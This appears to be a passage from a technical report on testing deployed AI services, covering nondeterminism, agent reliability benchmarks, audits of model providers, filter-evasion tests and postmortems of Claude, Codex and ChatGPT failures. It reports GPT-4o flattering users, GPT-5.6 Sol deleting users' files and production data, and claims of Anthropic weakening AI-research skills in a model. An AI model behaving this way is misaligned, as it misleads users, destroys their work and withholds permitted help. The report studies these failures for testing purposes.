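Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that language models give different answers to the same prompt because a chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time. A server also produces the same output when it processes exactly the same batch again, but a customer cannot control which other users' requests are in the batch.

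The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most likely token. It got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Both continuations are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment is therefore evidence that traffic can change the wording, but not that it lowers accuracy. Rounding presumably turns about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, since nothing about it should favour wrong tokens. If accuracy falls clearly under load, the tester should look for another cause, such as a backup model, shortened inputs or a bug like the 2025 compiler error at Anthropic, which gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and settings.

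Because of rounding, a test can't simply compare the text of replies at low and high load and report every difference as a failure. The tester needs to run the low-load condition twice as a control. If 6% of the answers change between the two low-load runs and 7% change between low and high load, the high load has had little effect. The experiment with reordered answer options lacked such a control.

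Developers can also remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the adding, to use the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another widely used engine, adopted these kernels within the same month.

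In the Microsoft paper *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that this fix requires a new version of every kernel and slows all requests, whether or not they need repeatable answers. Switching off batching would also work, but it severely reduces throughput. They instead propose "verified speculation", in which the engine generates tokens the usual way and then checks them. Any of these fixes can help a tester diagnose why answers differ between quiet and busy periods. If the answers still differ with the fix switched on, rounding is not the cause. The final measurement should use whatever settings customers get.

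### Breaking the tools on purpose

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, covers part of the joint design, with altered requests and injected faults but no heavy traffic. It tests agents in four simulated settings: scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It varies three things:

- Each task runs twice, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time.
- The wording of the task stays as it is, changes lightly (synonyms, other date formats) or changes more heavily (paraphrases, irrelevant details, corrections in the middle of the request).
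- The agent's tools either work or fail on about 17.5% of calls, for example by timing out, refusing requests because there are too many, or returning incomplete or outdated data.

The oracle checks the result of the agent's actions, not the text it writes. If the task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, a program checks that the $300 flight, and not the $500 one, has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. The metamorphic relation is that a reworded request must lead to the same final state, whatever steps the agent takes. This check takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, so it also suits probes during a load test.

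The main experiment ran 20 tasks under all of these conditions with two agent designs and two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. A further experiment on types of fault brought the total to 1,280 runs. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the heavier changes, a fall of 8.8 points. Gupta describes the fall as 8% to 9% for both models, but the reported figures for GPT-4o imply 95.0% and 88.75%, a fall of about six points. Gemini completed 84% of the tasks when altered requests were combined with faulty tools.

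The further experiment used one type of fault at a time:

| Faults | Tasks completed | Failures in 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 1 |
| Incomplete replies only | 97.5% | 2 |
| A mixture | 96.25% | 3 |
| Refusals for too many requests only | 93.75% | 5 |

Gupta concludes that refusals do the most damage. This is plausible because the agents often gave up after a refusal instead of waiting and trying again. But the table contains only 11 failures, and chance would produce a split as uneven as five against one about a fifth of the time. The comparison between agent designs is similarly weak. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures, recovered from 35 of 52.

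The paper also claims that a single run overstates reliability by 20% to 40%, but its results do not support so large a figure. In the worst two settings, the success rate was 87.5% for one run and 75% when two successes in a row were required, a gap of 12.5 points. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The method can be used on them unchanged, though a tester would need far more than 20 tasks to rank the types of fault.

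### Do two services run the same model?

The tests described so far compare a service with itself. Customers also need to compare services, because many companies sell access to the same open models through an API, the interface by which programs send requests. A provider may save money by quantising the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits. It may also add a hidden watermark to the text or set the model up incorrectly, and the customer sees only the replies.

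Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects ten replies per prompt from each. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The auditor then calculates

difference = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

where *A* is the average similarity among the trusted replies, *B* the average among the suspect replies, and *C* the average between the two groups, all for the same prompt. If both groups come from the same model with the same settings, the three averages are about equal and the difference is near zero. If *A* is 20, *B* is 22 and *C* is 18, the difference is 6. To find out whether chance could explain that, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and counts how often the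 shuffled difference is as large.

The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, so it detected the typical change about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit versions of a model from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services differed from the versions that Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. All of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

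A difference in wording does not necessarily mean worse answers. On programming exercises, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a later audit method, found little association between its two measures and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. However, one of the measures, which captures unusually large drifts between runs, coincided with falling success on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through long tasks on a computer's command line. Small changes may matter more when an agent takes many steps, because each step depends on the one before.

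Accuracy can also fall sharply when the identity check finds nothing wrong. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the requests go. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and audited three of them, with eight models each. The fingerprinting tool they used sends fixed questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model advertised. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4, a small open model.

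The fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but they answered about 37% of the questions in a medical exam correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause.

A test can also miss a real swap. The model that one service offered as GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9% on GPQA and the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6%, so questions of that kind would hardly reveal the swap. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%. An auditor therefore needs known-answer questions from the customer's own field as well as some that only a strong model can answer.

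Zhang and colleagues also tried the methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which model was running. The fingerprint wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the swaps. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%, so passing it is fairly weak evidence that a provider is honest.

Quantised models and partial swaps are the hardest to catch. If a provider sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model, the distribution of answers changes by a tenth as much as in a full swap, and a test that compares shares of answers needs about 100 times as many replies. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an earlier audit study that found output-based checks unreliable for detecting both quantisation and partial swaps. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), however, found that every type of probe it tested could detect when a provider ran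 a four-billion-parameter model in 4-bit instead of 16-bit form. For smaller models, the result depended on the probe.

Newer methods try to make audits cheap enough to repeat. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) asks a service many times to pick a letter, a number or a colour, and compares how often each answer comes up. Each reply takes only a few tokens, and the method works because a model's answers follow a stable distribution even when no answer is better. *Token Arena* (2026) continuously scores services on 1,024 fixed prompts by comparing their token probabilities with those from the model developer's own service. A score of at least 99.5 counts as faithful, 95 to 99.5 as drifted, and anything lower as quantised or modified. With cut-offs this fine, testers should also score the developer's service against itself, since rounding alone makes its replies vary with traffic.

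### Checking the providers of Kimi K2

After customers complained about Kimi K2 on other companies' services, Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each provider and measures schema accuracy and trigger similarity. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the required format. Trigger similarity measures how consistently the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's API does. If Moonshot's API calls a tool on 1,000 requests, the provider's copy on 1,100, and both on 900, the similarity is 2 × 900 / (1,000 + 1,100), or about 86%.

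Moonshot's API does not agree fully with itself either. Repeated runs of one version, K2-0905, had an average similarity of 84% and a lowest value of 82.7%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. These are some of the results from November 15, 2025:

| Service | Tool calls | Valid format | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
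| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | at least 80% |
| vLLM, run directly | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

The two measures catch different defects. Groq's calls all had the right format, but Groq often made them on different requests than Moonshot did. Together made its calls on the right requests, but more than a quarter of them were invalid. Moonshot also sells access to the model, so it is grading its competitors. But it has published its test program and half of the test requests, and anyone can repeat the measurement.

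The vLLM engineer's account explains how one set of downloaded numbers can behave so differently. Three faults in the surrounding software caused most of the early failures:

- vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
- It turned empty messages in the conversation history into a small data structure, and the text of that structure ended up in the prompt.
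- Its parser, which extracts tool calls from the reply, rejected otherwise valid calls when their label was in a slightly different format.

vLLM's contributors and Moonshot repaired the first two, which raised the number of valid tool calls from 218 to 1,007. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service has a component that stops the model from generating such calls, but vLLM had none. Five other services in the November test also had between 72% and 76% valid calls, and a likely reason is that they lacked such a component.

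Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of tests released in 2026 with the Kimi K2.6 model. The first test checks that a provider enforces the right sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused a significant share of the earlier complaints. It is followed by two tests with images, a set of mathematics problems that need very long answers, the tool-call test and a programming test. The long answers are meant to expose quantisation and errors in stored conversation data, which short benchmarks can miss. All the tests together took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. That is reasonable before a launch but too slow to repeat every hour, so a provider would still need a small set of probes in live traffic.

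### Testing commercial filters from outside

Metamorphic relations let an outsider test a commercial service without a trusted copy to compare it with. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, tested three services that detect abusive, pornographic or fraudulent messages: Google's Perspective, Baidu AI Cloud and Huawei Cloud. They read 2,000 real messages to see how people disguise such content, and derived 11 relations. Each relation takes a message the service flags and changes it in a way a human reader would see through. The service should flag the new version too.

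The error finding rate is the share of altered messages that the service no longer flags. For abusive messages, in percent:

| Change to the message | Google | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 83.9 | 22.7 | 63.4 |
| Words that sound alike | 73.4 | 26.8 | 77.4 |
| Characters that look alike | 19.4 | 28.0 | 75.9 |
| Inserted punctuation | 57.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Harmless sentences added | 41.7 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
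| Several changes at once | 75.1 | 30.5 | 79.8 |

Google's figures come from English messages and the others from Chinese ones, so the columns can't be used to rank the companies, and comparing results within each column is more useful. Baidu strips out unusual characters before it analyses a message, which would explain why inserted punctuation never fooled it. Combining several changes was no more effective than the best single change for Google and Baidu, and barely more effective for Huawei.

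Wang and colleagues asked two people to rate 1,100 altered messages, which scored an average of 4.51 out of 5 for still being toxic and 4.12 for being realistic. But these averages cover all the relations together, and the relation with the highest error rate, replacing a word with its initials, is also the one most likely to make a reader lose the meaning. Some of the decisions counted as errors in Google's 83.9% may therefore be reasonable.

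False alarms of this kind can be common. *LLMORPH* (2026) ran 561,267 metamorphic tests on three language models and found an average failure rate of 18%. When people checked 937 of the failures, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

*An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) later extended the method to images, and *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to speech. The speech study altered recordings in 14 ways and tested five commercial services, whose average error rates ranged from 16.7% for Nextdata to 51.1% for Tencent. Compressing the audio almost never caused errors, while ring modulation, which gives a voice a metallic sound, caused them 44% to 100% of the time. The averages therefore depend heavily on which changes the testers include. The study also tested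 each service on only 33 to 99 original recordings per type of content.

The 2023 figures describe the services as they were then. Google has changed Perspective without notice, which shifted the results of studies that relied on it, and the service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A company that depends on another provider's filter or model has to rerun its tests regularly and record the date of each result, because the provider can change the system at any time without changing its name or interface.

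## Which failures have got past the tests of running AI services?

A company that runs its own model can see which server answered a request, which settings were on and what its engineers changed the day before. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used that access to explain publicly how faults reached customers despite their tests. These accounts are unusually detailed, but each company chose which failures to write up.

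### Three bugs in Claude in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's, NVIDIA's and Google's chips, and sells them through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Before releasing a change to everyone, its engineers run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then try it on a small group of users. Three bugs got past these checks in August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September.

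On August 5, a router began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that would accept inputs of up to a million tokens. The share rose after engineers made a routine change on August 29 to how they spread traffic over the servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The router also tended to keep a conversation on the server where it started, so some users got poor replies repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

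Anthropic does not say how much worse the misrouted replies were. Suppose the wrong servers answered correctly 60% of the time and the right servers 90%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.24 points, and a tester would need about 250,000 probes before the change and as many after it to detect the fall reliably. With 16% misrouted, accuracy falls by 4.8 points, and the tester would need about 740 each time. A tester who sent probes directly to each group of servers would need only about 30 per group. Counting the short requests arriving at the long-input servers would be simpler still, since there should have been none.

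The failure required a short request to reach a long-input server, a pair that a covering array could contain. But a tester might well have excluded that pair as impossible, because the router existed to prevent it. Testers should keep combinations in the array that software is supposed to rule out.

The second bug began on August 25 with a wrong setting on the servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply to an English question could include Thai characters, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the software developer Willison, quotes a status notice in which Anthropic put the trouble with Opus 4.1 at 56.5 hours. Sonnet 4 had the problem for about a week. A program can spot Thai characters in an answer to an English question without knowing the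 right answer, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third bug was in the step that chooses the next token. Claude picks at random among the likely tokens, which the TPU servers found with a fast, approximate operation that might miss a few very unlikely ones. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished as well, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, which could produce different rankings of the top token. They added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they thought they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. Without the workaround, the fast operation could pick badly wrong tokens, though only at some batch sizes and in some model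 configurations.

The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models. Finding the most likely token has an exact right answer, unlike most of what a language model does. A tester can therefore run the fast operation and a full sort on the same probabilities, for every batch size the service uses, and check that both put the same token first. Testing only one small and one large batch could miss the fault, just as testing $200 and $305 misses the cash machine's mistake at $300.

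Anthropic gives several reasons for not noticing the bugs sooner. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody connected them with the traffic change made that day. The company now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

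Anthropic also states in the postmortem that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The rest of its account is consistent with that as a policy. But traffic determines batch size, and the compiler bug depended on batch size, so busy hours could have changed answer quality unintentionally.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, Claude Code users complained for six weeks that the product had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms depended on when people used it and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, attributes the decline to three changes to the software around the model. The API was unaffected, so testing the models there would not have revealed the problem.

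On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged this worthwhile. Users disagreed, and most stayed on the default even after the company made the setting easier to find. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The tests had correctly measured the loss in quality but could not measure how much users would mind it. A trial with some users on each default would have been a better guide.

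The second change, on March 26, concerned the model's record of its own reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. When a user came back after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, it went on clearing it at every later turn. Suppose a session has ten turns before the break, each with one block of reasoning:

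| Reply after the break | Reasoning the model should see | Reasoning it saw |
|---|---|---|
| First | Turn 10 | Turn 10 |
| Second | Turns 10 and 11 | Turn 11 |
| Third | Turns 10 to 12 | Turn 12 |

A bug made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive to users, with odd choices of tool. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check single functions), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program) and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

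The table suggests that a test could miss the bug because the first reply after a break is correct. To catch it, a test has to include the break, continue to the second reply and use a display setting that doesn't suppress the bug. As with the three switches, only a three-way array is certain to contain this combination. The test can move the program's clock forward instead of waiting an hour, and a program can count the blocks of reasoning in the request to the model, so nobody has to judge the reply.

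Each clearing also made the service reprocess text that it would otherwise have reused from its cache, and Anthropic thinks this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. An alarm on cache misses in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug without any test of quality. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, and the engineers already knew where to look.

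The last change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so the new line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. The line passed several weeks of internal testing and went out on April 16. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines one at a time to see their effect, and one evaluation showed that the new line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed it on April 20.

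A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks, a tester needs about 2,900 different tasks per version to detect it reliably. The line also did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, which removing one line at a time can miss. For a 40-line prompt, nine test prompts are enough to cover every pair of lines in all four combinations of present and absent. But most of those nine would lack many lines, and an assistant without half its instructions may fail for reasons that don't apply to the real product. Anthropic chose a simpler remedy. It will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every prompt change, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the exact version customers get.

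Willison remarked in 2025 that complaints about falling quality often turn out to be unfounded, but Willison (2026) concluded that this time they were "grounded in real problems". Complaints were the earliest evidence in both of Anthropic's cases, so a company that dismisses a rise in them as noise risks ignoring the first sign of a real failure.

Anthropic's April account also states that the company never intentionally degrades its models. That claim has become harder to take at face value where AI research is concerned. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, November 2026) reports the company's statement that it had removed undisclosed research safeguards from its Fable 5 model in June. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research "at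 serving time", but had limited some such skills while training Fable 5.2. An outsider could test for a safeguard triggered by topic by giving the model the same programming task twice, described once as AI research and once as something else. That test would not reveal a skill weakened in training, because the model would fail both versions.

### OpenAI's search for ghosts in Codex

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, attracted similar complaints in autumn 2025. Its team assigned a group of engineers to the problem full-time for a week. The resulting report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), describes several small faults and no single large one.

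The engineers ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware and found that some older machines did slightly worse. They also trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on details of their requests such as hardware, time of day and software version. These models gave some support to the finding, and the engineers retired the machines. When a conversation nears the maximum length, Codex has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Evaluations showed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made some replies switch language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

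One bug survived the search, and Fitch, an outside developer, dates it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security measure that first shipped on October 1, 2025. The measure stopped programs that Codex started from receiving the same environment variables (named settings that tell a program where to find things) as the user's own command line. The programs then fell back on other ways of working without showing an error message, and people reported only that Codex felt slow. Fitch sent OpenAI the cause and a way to reproduce the bug on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI fixed the bug the next day.

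The OpenAI team had compared every version of Codex from 0.40 onward, including 0.43, the first faulty one, and had seen no loss. This was probably because the bug appeared only in release builds with certain environment layouts, which the evaluation machines did not have. A test that prints and compares the environment variables inside and outside Codex would have found the bug on any machine with such a layout.

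### GPT-4o's flattery

The most widely noticed failure to get past such tests came from an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and involved no bug in the usual sense. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

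The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update also added a new score, or reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable replies well. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

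OpenAI's new model did well on the offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, programming, chat and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model and the company compared their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and released it.

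OpenAI says that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in this hands-on testing. But three employees said that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had created a chat channel to discuss the problem, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a Khaleej Times reprint of a New York Times investigation.

Users complained immediately. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the older version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, said OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

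More users in the A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the replies, and flattery makes people like them. Testing a metamorphic relation would have measured the flattery directly. The tester can present the same business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check that the model finds the same weaknesses both times. The tester can also have two users assert opposite opinions and check whether the model agrees with both, since it would then be flattering at least one of them.

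The changes also combined in a way that resembles an interaction a covering array could test. With three changes, each either included or left out, four versions of the model would cover every pair of settings. But each version needs a separate training run, and without a measure of sycophancy all four would have passed. Since the rollback, OpenAI has begun adding such a measure to its release tests, and it now treats problems with behaviour and personality as possible reasons to block a release.

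### Goblins

A harmless case shows how an unmeasured habit can grow. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had rewarded playful metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

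The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy setting. During training, mentions without the setting grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. One likely route is that developers reuse a model's replies as training examples for later versions. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but it had already started to train GPT-5.5. That model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex telling it not to.

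Nobody would think to test for the word "goblin" in advance, but a tester could compare how often two versions of a model use each word, separately for each personality. Checking so many words would flag some by chance, as with IBM's weak slices, so the limit on false alarms would have to be strict. The test would still find only habits of word choice.

A broader method, described in a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, uses language models to search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, and then to check whether ChatGPT did something wrong there. These conversations are roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. The method needs real conversations, so it works only after release. It might also have missed much of GPT-4o's flattery, which improved some users' moods.

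### Deleted files in July 2026

In July 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, had deleted their files and live data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three incidents. In one, the developer said the damage began after the model had finished the task. OpenAI had already documented related behaviour in its pre-release tests.

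Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained on July 16 what a handful of reports had in common, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The deletions happened most often when several conditions held together:

- The user had given Codex full access to the computer.
- No sandbox, which confines a program to a safe area, was in place.
- Automatic review of the model's actions was off.
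- The model tried to redefine HOME, the environment variable that holds the location of the user's personal files, so that it pointed to a temporary folder.
- The model then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

One way to make that mistake is to redefine HOME in one command and delete the directory it points to in another. If the two commands run separately, the new definition is lost before the deletion, and HOME points to the user's own files again. This would not explain the lost production databases that Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* also mentions, since those are usually on other machines.

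An array could include the first three conditions, which are settings, but not the last two, which are things the model does on its own. If the model did both in one session in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 sessions with the dangerous settings to be 95% sure of seeing one deletion. Choosing tasks that call for a temporary home folder would make the mistake more likely, so the tester would need fewer sessions. These could run on a disposable machine with decoy files, and checking whether the decoys survive takes no judgement.

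According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), OpenAI had changed Codex by August to check the target of a deletion before carrying it out. This is better protection than another test because it should work whatever combination of settings and mistakes occurs.

### Interactions, unmeasured qualities and accepted losses

Most of these failures were interactions between conditions that were each harmless alone. Two others got through mainly because nobody was measuring the quality that went wrong. The lower reasoning effort fits neither group, because Anthropic had measured the loss and accepted it.

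| Failure | Kind | Conditions or cause | A check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | Interaction | Short request, long-input server | Count short requests on those servers |
| Claude: stray characters | Interaction | Google's chips, certain models | Scan replies for unexpected scripts |
| Claude: compiler bug | Interaction | Batch size, model configuration | Compare with an exact sort |
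| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Interaction | Long break, second reply, display setting | Count blocks of reasoning |
| Claude Code: prompt line | Interaction | The new line, other prompt changes | Broader evaluations for each line |
| Codex: slow commands | Interaction | Release build, environment layout | Compare environment variables |
| Codex: deleted files | Interaction, in part | Three settings and two actions by the model | Decoy files |
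| GPT-4o: flattery | Unmeasured quality | Several training changes together | The same plan with different owners |
| ChatGPT: goblins | Unmeasured quality | A reward for playful style | Word counts by personality |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Accepted loss | A new default | A trial with users on each default |

Five of the seven interactions were faults in ordinary software around the model: a router, a server setting, a compiler, a cache and a program launcher. For each of them, the check in the last column has a definite right result, so the tester doesn't have to judge the quality of an answer. The companies relied mostly on benchmark scores, which are poor at finding such faults because a model can get a task right even when something underneath it is broken. Even with an array that included all the right combinations, the companies would probably have missed several of these faults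 if they had judged the results by the same scores.

The table also makes the arrays look easier to design than they were. Batch size, break length and environment layout are obvious factors once somebody has found the bug, but there can be many other candidates. During the Codex investigation, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing 80 more. If each flag has only two settings, eleven configurations cover every pair of settings for 140 flags, so running an evaluation on each configuration is practical. However, this works only for factors that have been listed, and nobody had listed "second reply after an hour's break" as a condition to test.

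## Why does a passing test suite not guarantee correct behaviour?

Most of the faulty versions of Claude, Codex and ChatGPT had passed their makers' tests before customers ran into the faults. A passing test suite shows that a model behaves correctly only if the tester listed every condition that matters, untested inputs behave like the tested ones, the test oracle detects wrong answers, and the model would give the same results later. Testers can rarely be sure of any of these assumptions. Even when all four hold, the number of tests limits what a passing suite can establish.

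### One input for a whole class

A test generator cannot add a factor that the tester left out. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, point out that a program has a finite number of faults, so some way of dividing its inputs into classes would expose them all. But a tester who doesn't yet know the faults cannot know which division would do this.

One test input can represent a class of inputs only if the class is homogeneous, meaning that the system handles all of its inputs correctly or fails on all of them. In tests of a pedestrian detector, the class "night" covers a lit shopping street, an unlit country road and a wet road full of reflected headlights. A detector that passes on the shopping street may fail on the country road. Splitting "night" into narrower classes helps, but clothing, distance and dirt on the camera still vary within each one.

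Hamlet and Taylor prove that one test per class of inputs is enough if every input in the class has the same correct output and the program also gives the same output for all of them. For example, a program that sorts triangles into equilateral, isosceles and scalene may classify one equilateral triangle correctly but also print "equilateral" for some isosceles triangles. Those triangles would form a class of their own, and to find out whether that class is empty, the tester would have to know the program's output for every isosceles triangle, which would make the test unnecessary.

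### Verdicts that are wrong or do not repeat

Oracles both raise false alarms and miss real failures. A false alarm wastes the time of whoever investigates it. *VLTest* compared 110,152 apparent joint failures with the matching inputs in which only the picture, only the text or neither had changed, and ruled out 22.5% of them. A missed failure is worse because it looks like a pass, so nobody investigates it. Suppose the shop's support assistant tells a customer that the return period is 60 days. If the judge is a language model without access to the shop's actual 30-day limit, the reply will pass however often the tester repeats the test.

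A test can also pass by luck. If the assistant mishandles a message 5% of the time, a test of that message has a 95% chance of passing once and about a 60% chance of passing ten times in a row. A few of the tests that passed for Wan and Wang failed on a second run, even though the models were set to always pick the most likely token.

### The 3/*n* rule

Suppose the tester draws *n* messages at random from those that customers really send, and the assistant answers all of them correctly. As with the messages for a single row, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true failure rate. That chance falls to 5% when

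*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, and statisticians express this by saying that the rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

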